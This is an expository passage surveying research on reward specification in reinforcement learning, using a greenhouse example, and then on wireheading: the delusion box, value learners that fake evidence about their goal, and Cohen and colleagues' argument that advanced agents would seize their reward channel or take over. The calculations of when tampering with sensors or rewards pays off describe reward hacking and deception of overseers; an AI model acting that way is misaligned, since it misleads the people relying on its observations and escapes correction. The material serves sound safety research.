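People can't be expected to have a belief about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge a few features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, the designer can count their approval in favour of grasping.

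In their model, the return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value, and the evaluator's score uses the strengths they believe are present. Suppose the gardener values warmth at R₁ and electricity use at R₂, and can see both the thermometer and an electricity meter. After a "warm" reading with the meter running, the gardener believes the strengths are 0.9 and 1 and gives a score of 0.7. After a "cold" reading with the meter idle, the strengths are 0.1 and 0 and the score is 0.1. The designer can then solve two equations:

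0.9R₁ + R₂ = 0.7

0.1R₁ = 0.1

The solution is R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −0.2. Without the meter, the gardener might guess electricity use from the temperature, making both strengths 0.9 after a "warm" reading and 0.1 after a "cold" one. The scores then determine only the sum, R₁ + R₂ = 0.8. Values of 3 and −2.2 would fit equally well, but they would make waiting better than heating, when heating is better under the true values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

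Designers rarely know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that a broader list of features can replace the evaluator's true list if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true list allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest deriving such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but present this idea as preliminary and have not tested it.

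## Testing whether a reward function can express the intended goal

Designers often know which policies they would accept, but not whether any reward function would make an agent prefer those policies to the rest. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that tests this. The designer supplies a model of the environment and a description of the wanted behaviour, and the algorithm either finds a Markov reward function that fits or shows that none exists.

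The test applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always knows the current state. It covers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and it treats the discount as part of the environment.

### Three ways to describe a task

Suppose the greenhouse has a left bed and a right bed. The agent tends them on alternate days, starting with the left. Each day it either heats the bed or waits. The state is the bed it is tending, so there are four deterministic policies: heat both beds, only the left, only the right, or neither.

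The simplest description of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A gardener who wants to compare heated and unheated seedlings, for example, would accept heating only the left bed or only the right. A reward function expresses this task if the acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. A looser definition lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

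A designer can also rank policies and may leave some unranked. The gardener might prefer heating both beds to heating only the left, and heating only the left to heating neither, but have no view on heating only the right.

The remaining way to define the goal is to order trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses this ordering if ranking the trajectories by discounted return gives the same order. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching a goal safely in fewer than thirty steps, or else reaching a subgoal in fewer than twenty.

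A reward function should rank all policies correctly, not just make the best one optimal, because an agent in a complicated environment is unlikely to find the best policy. For example, an agent that has to reach a goal quickly may fail by walking into a fire or by never leaving the start, and most designers would prefer one of these failures to the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) also point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that asking only for the best policy to be optimal would make the question trivial, because any deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action.

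### Two tasks that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the door to the right bed is locked, so the agent tends the left bed every day. The gardener wants it to wait at the left bed, and to heat the right one if it gets there. Because it never does, a policy that waits at both beds produces the same history as the policy the gardener wants, and no reward function can give the two policies different values.

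Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the task. In their framework, a preference between policies must come from a preference between the histories they produce, so two policies with identical histories are equally good. The gardener's wish still makes sense as a plan for an unlikely event. If the model included even a 1% chance that someone unlocks the door, the two policies would produce different histories, and a reward for heating the right bed would distinguish between them.

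The seedling experiment is harder to repair. Let action 1 be heating and action 2 waiting, and let V₁₂ be the value of heating the left bed and waiting at the right. The agent's actions do not affect which bed comes next, so every policy visits the beds equally often. If L and R are the discounted numbers of visits to the left and right beds, the four values are

V₁₂ = L × r(left, heat) + R × r(right, wait)

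V₂₁ = L × r(left, wait) + R × r(right, heat)

V₁₁ = L × r(left, heat) + R × r(right, heat)

V₂₂ = L × r(left, wait) + R × r(right, wait)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, V*, then the values of the two unwanted policies, V₁₁ and V₂₂, also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unwanted ones optimal too. The looser version also fails, because the two pairs of values could not have the same sum if each acceptable policy had a higher value than both unwanted ones.

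Abel and colleagues note that this task stays inexpressible whatever the discount and however the actions affect the next state. If both wanted policies are optimal and reach both beds, then heating and waiting are both optimal at each bed, so every combination of them is optimal too. If one of the wanted policies never reaches the right bed, its choice there makes no difference, so an unwanted policy ties with it. They give a more familiar task of the same kind, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in the direction it chose.

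According to Bowling and colleagues, the experiment violates temporal γ-indifference, the axiom behind Markov rewards. Under that axiom, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it. The gardener's preference does reverse, because the agent should leave the right bed cold if it has heated the left one and heat the right bed if it hasn't.

The looser version of the test accepts some tasks that the strict version rejects. Suppose the gardener wants at least one heated bed, so only heating neither is unacceptable. Giving the other three policies equal values, as the strict version requires, would force V₂₂ to the same value. But a reward of 1 for heating either bed puts all three above V₂₂, which is enough for the looser version.

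The original 2021 theorem establishes only that some finite environments have an inexpressible set of policies. Abel and Ho restate it as if this were true of every finite environment, which is false. In an environment with one state, each policy is a single action, so the designer can assign a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest.

### How the algorithm works

The first step is to calculate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, counting later visits for less:

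ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The value of a policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. With two beds and a discount of 0.9, the agent makes 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26 discounted visits to the left bed and 0.9 times as many, about 4.74, to the right bed.

Each policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, which are the unknowns. A computer can therefore look for suitable rewards by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities.

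The equations require all acceptable policies to have the same value. The inequalities require each acceptable policy's value to exceed that of certain unacceptable ones by at least a margin, ε, which the program maximizes. The rewards must stay within fixed limits, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest margin is above 0, the program has found a reward function that expresses the task, and if not, no such function exists.

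The program needs inequalities only for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. These are enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it becomes optimal. A series of such improvements that starts from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside the set would be one that the inequalities make worse than the acceptable policies. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable, so a series that starts from an unacceptable policy must enter the set. The last policy before it enters is covered by the inequalities, and the starting policy is no better than that one, so it is also worse than the acceptable policies.

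This shortcut saves a lot of work. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 one-action deviations.

For the seedling experiment, let x be the extra reward for heating the left bed instead of waiting there, and y the extra reward for heating the right. The conditions are

Equal values for the acceptable policies: 5.26x = 4.74y

Better than heating neither: 5.26x ≥ ε

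Better than heating both: 4.74y ≤ −ε

Since 5.26x and 4.74y are equal, both would have to be at least ε and at most −ε, which is impossible for any ε above 0, so the program finds no reward function. If the gardener accepts only heating the left bed, the two no longer have to be equal. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best solution then assigns a reward of 1 to heating the left bed and 1 to waiting at the right bed, which gives a margin of 4.74.

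The programs for the two kinds of ordering are similar, with one condition for each comparison the designer makes. All three programs run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the input, but only if the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for policy orderings if each reward must be 0 or 1, because a choice of such rewards can encode a solution to a hard logical puzzle.

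### How often random tasks fail

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The environment usually had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and fixed, randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, how random the environment was, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

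In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed by a reward function. More tasks passed the looser version of the test than the strict one. Sets of acceptable policies were harder to express when they were larger or when their policies had little in common. The seedling experiment is a small example of this difficulty, since its two acceptable policies differ at every bed.

These results show that such tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples, but not how often a designer will encounter one. People don't choose goals by drawing policies at random, and Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they tested.

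They also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function the algorithm designed, using a grid of four by three cells with a wall, a goal and a fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent is extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it chooses a direction that cannot take it into the fire and relies on slips to make progress.

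The agent learned over 250 attempts of ten steps each, using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state. On average over 50 runs, the designed reward quickly led it to one of the acceptable policies. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to policies close but not identical to the acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues claim only that the designed reward conveys a different goal, not that it is better. The designed reward also contains much more information, because the designer had to work out the acceptable policies before the agent started.

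### One reward for several environments

A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face needs a single reward function that works in all the likely ones. Abel and colleagues prove that such a function may not exist, even if each environment, taken separately, has a reward function that expresses the task.

Their proof uses two places, A and B. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other place. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. An agent that does this ends up staying in A in the first environment and in B in the second. A reward that depends only on the agent's location would have to favour A in the first environment and B in the second.

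The conflict disappears if the reward can also depend on the action, since the designer can directly reward action 1 in A and action 2 in B. Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar conflicts exist for such rewards, but the two beds give an example for policy orderings. Suppose the gardener ranks heating both beds first, heating neither last, and heating only the left equal to heating only the right. Let x and y be the extra reward for heating the left and right beds. With alternating beds, the tie requires 5.26x = 4.74y, or x = 0.9y. In a second greenhouse, the agent starts at the left bed and then goes to a random bed each morning. It makes 5.5 discounted visits to the left bed and 4.5 to the right, so the tie requires x ≈ 0.82y. No positive x and y satisfy both equations.

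This conflict depends on an exact tie. If the gardener doesn't mind which single bed comes out slightly ahead, a reward of 1 for heating either bed works in both greenhouses.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit, but their method also works with a finite list of candidate environments. The designer can put the conditions for all of them into one linear program, which finds a single reward function that satisfies them if one exists.

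The designer should also ask why the same actions would be right in different environments. A designer who wanted the agent to be in A could use the same reward in both of Abel's environments and let the agent find out which action takes it there. Bowling and colleagues define goals by outcomes partly because an agent whose goal is a list of actions has little left to work out.

### Adding memory or more reward signals

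The goal in the seedling experiment can be expressed as a reward function if the state includes yesterday's action and the reward is 1 whenever today's action is different. An agent that heats only one of the beds then receives 1 every day from the second day on, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. An agent that heats both beds or neither receives nothing. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the problem by constructing such a state. The memory of a reward machine would serve the same purpose.

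*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) presents algorithms for an agent that must learn what to remember, such as whether an earlier request for coffee is still open.

Memory helps only if a single history contains all the relevant choices. Suppose the agent in the original greenhouse waits on the first day, reads the thermometer, and then heats or waits on the second. The gardener wants it to respond to the thermometer in some way, either by heating only after "warm" or by heating only after "cold". The value of a policy is

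0.34 × u("warm", action after "warm") + 0.66 × u("cold", action after "cold")

This sum has the same form as the values for the two beds, so no utility, even one that depends on the entire history, can make only the two responsive policies optimal. The agent gets only one reading, and its history doesn't show what it would have done after the other.

Another repair is to use several reward signals, with a lower limit on the expected total of each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, applies this to the task of taking a different action in each of two states. In the greenhouse, heating would add 1 to one signal and −1 to the other, and the agent's discounted totals would have to be at least 2 and −8. Together these limits require between 2 and 8 discounted days of heating:

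| Policy | First signal (at least 2) | Second signal (at least −8) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat both beds | 10 | −10 | No |
| Heat only the left | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Heat only the right | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Heat neither | 0 | 0 | No |

Miura explains the result geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and each signal with its limit divides the space along a flat boundary. One signal is enough if the region spanned by the acceptable points does not overlap the region spanned by the unacceptable ones. Here the regions are two line segments that cross at their midpoints, so one signal fails. Several signals are enough if no unacceptable point lies inside the acceptable region, and the designer then needs at most one signal per unacceptable policy. For deterministic policies, several signals always work unless an acceptable and an unacceptable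 policy have the same visit frequencies, as with the locked door.

The guarantee covers only the policies on the designer's list. An agent that tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to heat has totals of 5 and −5, so it satisfies both limits but still ruins the experiment. Adding more signals cannot exclude it, because its visit frequencies are the average of those of the two acceptable policies. The reward with memory gives it only 4.5 instead of 9, so memory is clearly the better repair for this task.

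Several signals also require a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the signals can. Suppose the designer ranks policies by the lower of their total scores on two signals. One policy scores 4 and 0, another scores 0 and 4, and an even mixture of the two scores 2 and 2. The designer prefers the mixture to both, but under a single reward its value would be the average of theirs, so it could not rank above both. A single reward also cannot express strict priorities or minimum thresholds, except in trivial cases. Designers can still use several of these rules through specialized learning methods that don't require a single reward.

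### Goals about what could happen

Some goals require only that the agent be able to do something, such as "You should always be able to return to the start." Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what is possible. For example, the agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it could not return to the start.

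The kind of temporal logic described earlier cannot express this requirement, because it describes only what happens in a history. Computation tree logic, which also describes possible continuations, can express many such requirements.

Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary Markov reward can express any modal task in one known environment, because the designer can insert that environment's transition probabilities into the modal reward. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking of policies. Suppose the gardener wants the agent always to be able to heat the bed. Running out of wood should incur a penalty if the only heater is a wood stove, but not if there is also an electric heater. A reward that depends only on the amount of wood would be the same in both greenhouses.

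Modal goals can make an agent safer when its model is wrong. An agent trained in a simulation could learn to avoid both unsafe states and any state from which it might quickly reach one. This would give it some protection if the simulation underestimated the danger. Work on preventing side effects often has a similar aim, such as keeping the agent from doing things it cannot undo.

Skalse and Abate argue that working out a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should let an agent pursue a task in an environment nobody has described. This is a good objection to writing the list by hand, but a weaker one if the agent learns a model and uses it to calculate what is possible.

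A designer who has a prior over candidate environments can also treat the unknown environment as a hidden state and convert the modal reward into a reward for histories, as with the heater of unknown strength. If the agent believes with probability 0.7 that there is a working electric heater, it receives 0.3 times the full penalty for running out of wood. However, the converted reward might not rank the policies correctly in each environment. The designer must also decide what "able" means in a stochastic environment, where returning to the start may be possible but very unlikely.

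### Comparing goal languages

Each way of specifying a goal can express some goals but not others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. In this comparison, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

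The formalisms cannot all be ranked on a single scale of expressiveness, because reward machines, temporal logic and long-run averages can each express a task that the other two cannot. A few very general formalisms can express everything the less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimize in general. They also warn that most methods for learning a reward function from people assume a Markov reward, which restricts the goals those methods can recover.

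In September 2026, Abel and Ho compared goal languages by both their practical advantages and what they can express. These are some of their ratings, with the Markov reward as the baseline:

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Baseline |
| Long-run average reward | Yes | Greater |
| Distribution of returns | Yes | Same |
| Reward with constraints | Yes | Greater |
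| Strict priorities among rewards | No | Greater |
| Accepting any good enough result | Unknown | Greater |
| First-order logic | Yes | Same |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Greater, including patterns over time |
| Reward programs | Varies | Greater, including patterns over time and combined goals |

The rating for distributions applies to agents that learn the whole distribution but still maximize its average. Learning the distribution does not change their goal, but it can help them apply what they learn to new situations.

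A language the table labels "greater" may still be unable to express some goals that a Markov reward can. For instance, a long-run average ignores early rewards, which a discounted sum counts. A designer should therefore use the table to find candidate languages, then check whether they can express the particular goal.

Abel and Ho also consider how easily a designer can combine goals. They describe a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the large piece and a small pink one on another. If it wants all three, averaging the best routes for those two goals may lead it straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Under certain assumptions, designers can combine ordinary rewards this way using "and", "or" and "not", so that "run the marathon" and "do not get injured" become a single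 goal.

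## Checking what the best policy does to the agent's own observations

Abel and colleagues' test needs a complete list of the agent's possible actions. If the designer forgets one, such as holding the thermometer to a lamp, a reward function can pass the test and still lead to a policy nobody wanted. The designer should therefore also work out what the best policy would be if the agent could control its own observations.

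### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represent this control as a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box applies a function d to every observation:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation the inner environment sends, and o is the one the agent receives. Each of the agent's actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

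The greenhouse has two readings, so there are four functions: leave the reading alone, swap it, always show "warm" and always show "cold". The lamp was a crude version of always showing "warm", but using it took up the agent's action for the morning. With the box, the agent can alter the reading and still heat or wait.

Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the box's program, and that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they don't have rigorous proofs for all of them. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

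They compare four agents that all choose actions as AIXI does. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to future steps:

| Agent | Utility after a history h | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving each time |
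| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts the next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

In the last row, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history. All the programs are deterministic, so each observation either fits a program or rules it out.

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-maximizing agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

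P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an agent that earns 0.74 a day by heating, the limit is about 0.79. This is cautious because it assumes a failed attempt earns nothing. If a lamp that doesn't work still leaves the usual 34% chance of a "warm" reading, the agent should try it when P is above 0.61. If programming the box doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above 0 is enough to make it worth trying. Once the box shows "warm" every day, heating and waiting earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to care for the seeds.

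The goal-seeking agent gains from the box only if the box is faster. Suppose its goal is three "warm" readings in a row. The box can produce them in three days, which is worth 1/2³ = 0.125 when the weight halves daily. Heating every day is worth about 0.063, because "cold" readings cause delays. The agent should use the box if it is at least slightly more than 50% sure that the box works. Without a discount, both methods would eventually succeed with probability 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the box.

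Because the world is noisy, the prediction-seeking agent can predict the thermometer correctly only 74% of the time if it heats and 66% if it waits, but 100% of the time if it fixes the reading. Ring and Orseau explain why it would come to believe the box exists before it understood the rest of its environment. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent makes about log₂(1/w) errors before it accepts a hypothesis with weight w. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, the agent accepts that there is a box after about three errors. Identifying one particular environment with a weight of 1/1,024 takes about ten. The agent can avoid most of the later errors by switching to the box.

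The reward-maximizing agent only has to replace the reward, so it can still receive true information about everything else. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

### The agent that wants to be surprised

The knowledge-seeking agent gets the most utility by making its history as improbable as possible, which means ruling out as many programs as it can. If it sets the box to show "warm" every day, every program that contains a box predicts "warm" every day, so the agent can't rule out any of them. It learns more by looking at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue that under the best policy, this agent may try the box but won't use it consistently. They make the argument for an agent that already knows its environment and expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

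They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence. A designer with any other goal, such as keeping seedlings alive, would find this hard to accept, because an agent that wants to know how seedlings die has a reason to kill some. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the design is too specialized and looks for a way to stop agents with ordinary goals from using the box.

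### Utility from a learned model

The three agents that use the box all get their utility from what they receive, regardless of what they did to receive it. When the greenhouse agent's reward was the probability that the bed was warm, given both its action and the reading, using the lamp gained it nothing. Calculating that probability required a known model, whereas Hibbard's agent first learns a model and then calculates its utility from it.

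During a training period, the agent looks for the program q that best explains its history, weighing how well q fits against how long it is:

q₀ = argmax(q) P(h | q) × 2^−|q|

It then calculates the utility of a history as in the earlier conversion, by averaging u(h, z) over the possible hidden states z, but uses q₀ as the model.

The designer has to define u(h, z) before anyone knows what q₀ will look like. The definition therefore starts as a description, such as "the temperature of the seed bed", which the agent matches to some part of the model it has learned.

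Hibbard's main example has three hidden switches, s, r and v, each on or off. They usually run through a fixed cycle of seven settings, but at each step there is a 1% chance that s takes the wrong value. The agent sees s and v on displays that it can override, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever its action matches r, which it never sees. Because r always equals the previous value of s, the agent can match it every time by watching the displays. The best policy leaves the displays alone, because an agent that overrides them has to extrapolate from its last real observation. After about 70 steps its guesses are right only 72% of the time, and they eventually become no better than chance.

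Here, the agent avoids the box because the environment is noisy. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to avoid the box. The original greenhouse is noisy, but the agent has no reason to avoid the box there either. Heat does not carry over, so today's reading doesn't help the agent choose tomorrow's action, and an agent that knows the heater is strong gets 0.8 a day by heating whether or not it tampers with the thermometer. The seeds do equally well either way, but tampering would mislead a gardener who also reads the thermometer.

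The method depends on the description matching the right thing in the learned model, but it might match nothing or several things. Hibbard concedes that the method cannot work when the designer knows nothing about the environment. A run of coincidences could also lead the agent to a false model. Hibbard supports the method with two examples and does not claim a general proof. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger without any delusion box. That is true, but an agent whose model is wrong only about its own sensors might work well for a long time before anyone noticed.

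### Learning the goal from evidence

Sometimes the designer can't describe the goal at all, but can say what would count as evidence for it. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners" for this case. As *Value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion, explains, such an agent has a set of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each a probability after any history. It values an action at

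Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

where the first sum covers the possible future histories and the second the utility functions. The probabilities P(u | h) are the ones the agent will have at the end of the history, so it takes into account that it will learn more about its goal.

An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal can choose actions that produce convenient evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example with chess. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to show 1, it will become certain that losing was the goal, because only the second function fits a reward of 1 after a loss. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral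 position at 0, so it chooses to lose.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents manipulate what they learn about their values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. Everitt and Hutter adapt a principle from that paper: an action should not change what the agent expects to believe about its goal. For example, you learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, not by deciding to open it.

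### A condition on the agent's predictions

Everitt and Hutter's agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability of receiving the reward r in state s, including any tampering with the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given the agent's current doubts about its goal. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. After a loss, C gives a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1 and 2/3 to a reward of −1. If the sensor always shows 1, B gives that reward a probability of 1. The two disagree, so the plan is forbidden.

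The proof that this works is short. Let C(u) be the agent's current probability for the utility function u. Under an allowed action, its average future probability is

Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) × Σ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel because they are equal, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1 because the sums cover all rewards. The agent therefore values each action by the states it leads to, using its current beliefs about the goal. Losing is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives.

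Everitt and Hutter prove that without the condition, an agent using the scheme values every action exactly as a reward-maximizing agent would, because after receiving a reward of r, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to the current state.

The paper describes two other distortions as allowed in the chess example: a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By the paper's own definition, they are allowed only in the neutral position, where the true reward is 0 anyway. After a loss, the swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, and the agent would value losing at 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The condition correctly forbids the swap in this case.

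Sensor noise that the agent doesn't cause is a bigger problem. Suppose the sensor confuses 1 and −1 in 10% of cases. After a loss it shows 1 with probability 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.367 rather than 1/3, so the condition would forbid an action that involves no tampering. The designer can fix this by including the error rate in C(r | s, u). The proof still holds, because it requires only that the probabilities of the rewards add up to 1 for each utility function. But the designer then has to know the error rate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if B and C match only approximately.

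The result also rests on several other assumptions:

- B and C agree whenever the sensor is working properly.
- At least one action meets the condition.
- Sensors do not become distorted unless the agent deliberately distorts them.
- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions for later work.

A small simulation combined five ordinary states with four sensor settings: correct, reversed, always −3 and always 3. The reward-maximizing agent always picked the setting that showed 3. The restricted agent first used two states with a working sensor to assign probabilities to ten possible utility functions. Under most of the simulation parameters tested, it could then take only actions that left the sensor alone. The simulation provides little evidence about harder environments because the agent could choose its next state directly.

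A more awkward gap is that one of the possible utility functions might assign utility to the reward signal itself. This function fits any reward the sensor shows, whether or not the sensor has been tampered with, so no reward can be evidence against it. An agent that believed this was the true utility function would tamper with the sensor, and would be right to do so by its own standards. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function's prior weight may be small enough not to matter.

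### Would advanced agents take over their own rewards?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this problem is very general. If people give an agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was sending the reward, and no observation can prove this wrong.

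Suppose the gardener scores the seedlings every day and types the score into a computer. One hypothesis is that the agent's reward depends on the health of the seedlings. Another is that it depends on the number in the computer. As long as nobody interferes with the computer, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent can't tell from experience which is true. It can test them by typing in a perfect score itself. If its reward goes up, the first hypothesis is false.

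Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let honest work earn 0.7 a day, and let typing in a score earn 1 a day if the second hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The agent gives the second hypothesis a probability w. With 100 days left, testing on the first day and then acting on the result is worth

w × 100 + (1 − w) × 99 × 0.7 = 69.3 + 30.7w

Honest work throughout is worth 70, so the agent should test when w is above about 2.3%. With only one day left, w would have to be above 70%.

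The argument holds only if the agent thinks of the second hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person. The agent's prior must also not favour the intended meaning too strongly, and the test must have little downside. Finally, the agent must have actions that can reach the reward system and be able to overcome anyone who tries to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* describes this last condition as the assumption that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible. The article also notes that the argument does not apply to simple systems with very restricted actions.

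*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already warned that a sufficiently powerful agent could take over the world and then set its own reward to the maximum. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes one way this could hurt people. The agent would compete with them for energy and might leave none for growing food. This outcome goes well beyond tampering, and some critics argue that it doesn't follow from the stated assumptions alone.

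The most common objection is that training an agent with rewards does not necessarily make reward its goal. Similarly, a monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because it would change what he cares about. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this question with Cohen. Elsewhere, he replies to critics that if an agent refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it is in practice maximizing reward, whatever its deeper motives. This is convincing for AIXI and the other agents defined here, which maximize expected reward by definition, but whether trained systems fit that description is an open question.

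Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. An agent could plan only a short way ahead, which in the example raises the threshold for testing from 2.3% to 70%. It could imitate people instead of maximizing anything, or infer their goals from their behaviour. It could be averse to risk. Or it could use quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better actions a person might take, so that it rarely picks an extreme one.

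### Surprise and information in a noisy world

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward signal to take over, but Ring and Orseau defined theirs for deterministic programs. Their utility function, −ρ(h), has a serious flaw in a noisy world because it doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance.

Surprise is usually measured in bits, as −log₂ of an observation's probability. Each toss of a fair coin gives −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, however many times the agent has tossed it. An agent rewarded for surprise can therefore toss the coin forever and receive 1 bit of reward per toss. It also has a reason to use the delusion box again if the box can display random noise.

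In 2013 Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed paying for information about the environment instead. The expected information from an action is the agent's average surprise minus the surprise that would remain if it knew the true environment:

information = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) × H(ν)

H is the average surprise under the mixture ξ or a candidate ν, and w(ν) is the candidate's current weight. For a coin known to be fair, the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the coin is instead equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first toss shows heads with probability 0.75, so the average surprise under the mixture is 0.81 bits. The average surprise is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, which gives a weighted average of 0.5 bits. The expected information is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. If the toss comes up tails, the agent knows the coin is fair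 and gains no information from further tosses.

The same calculation works for the second-hand heater, which may be strong or weak. Suppose the agent can spend each morning heating, waiting or tossing a fair coin:

| Action | Average surprise (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the fair coin | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.92 | 0 |
| Heat, with no readings yet | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Heat, after one "cold" reading | 0.96 | 0.13 |
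| Heat, after two "cold" readings | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Heat, once the strength is known | 0.83 | 0 |

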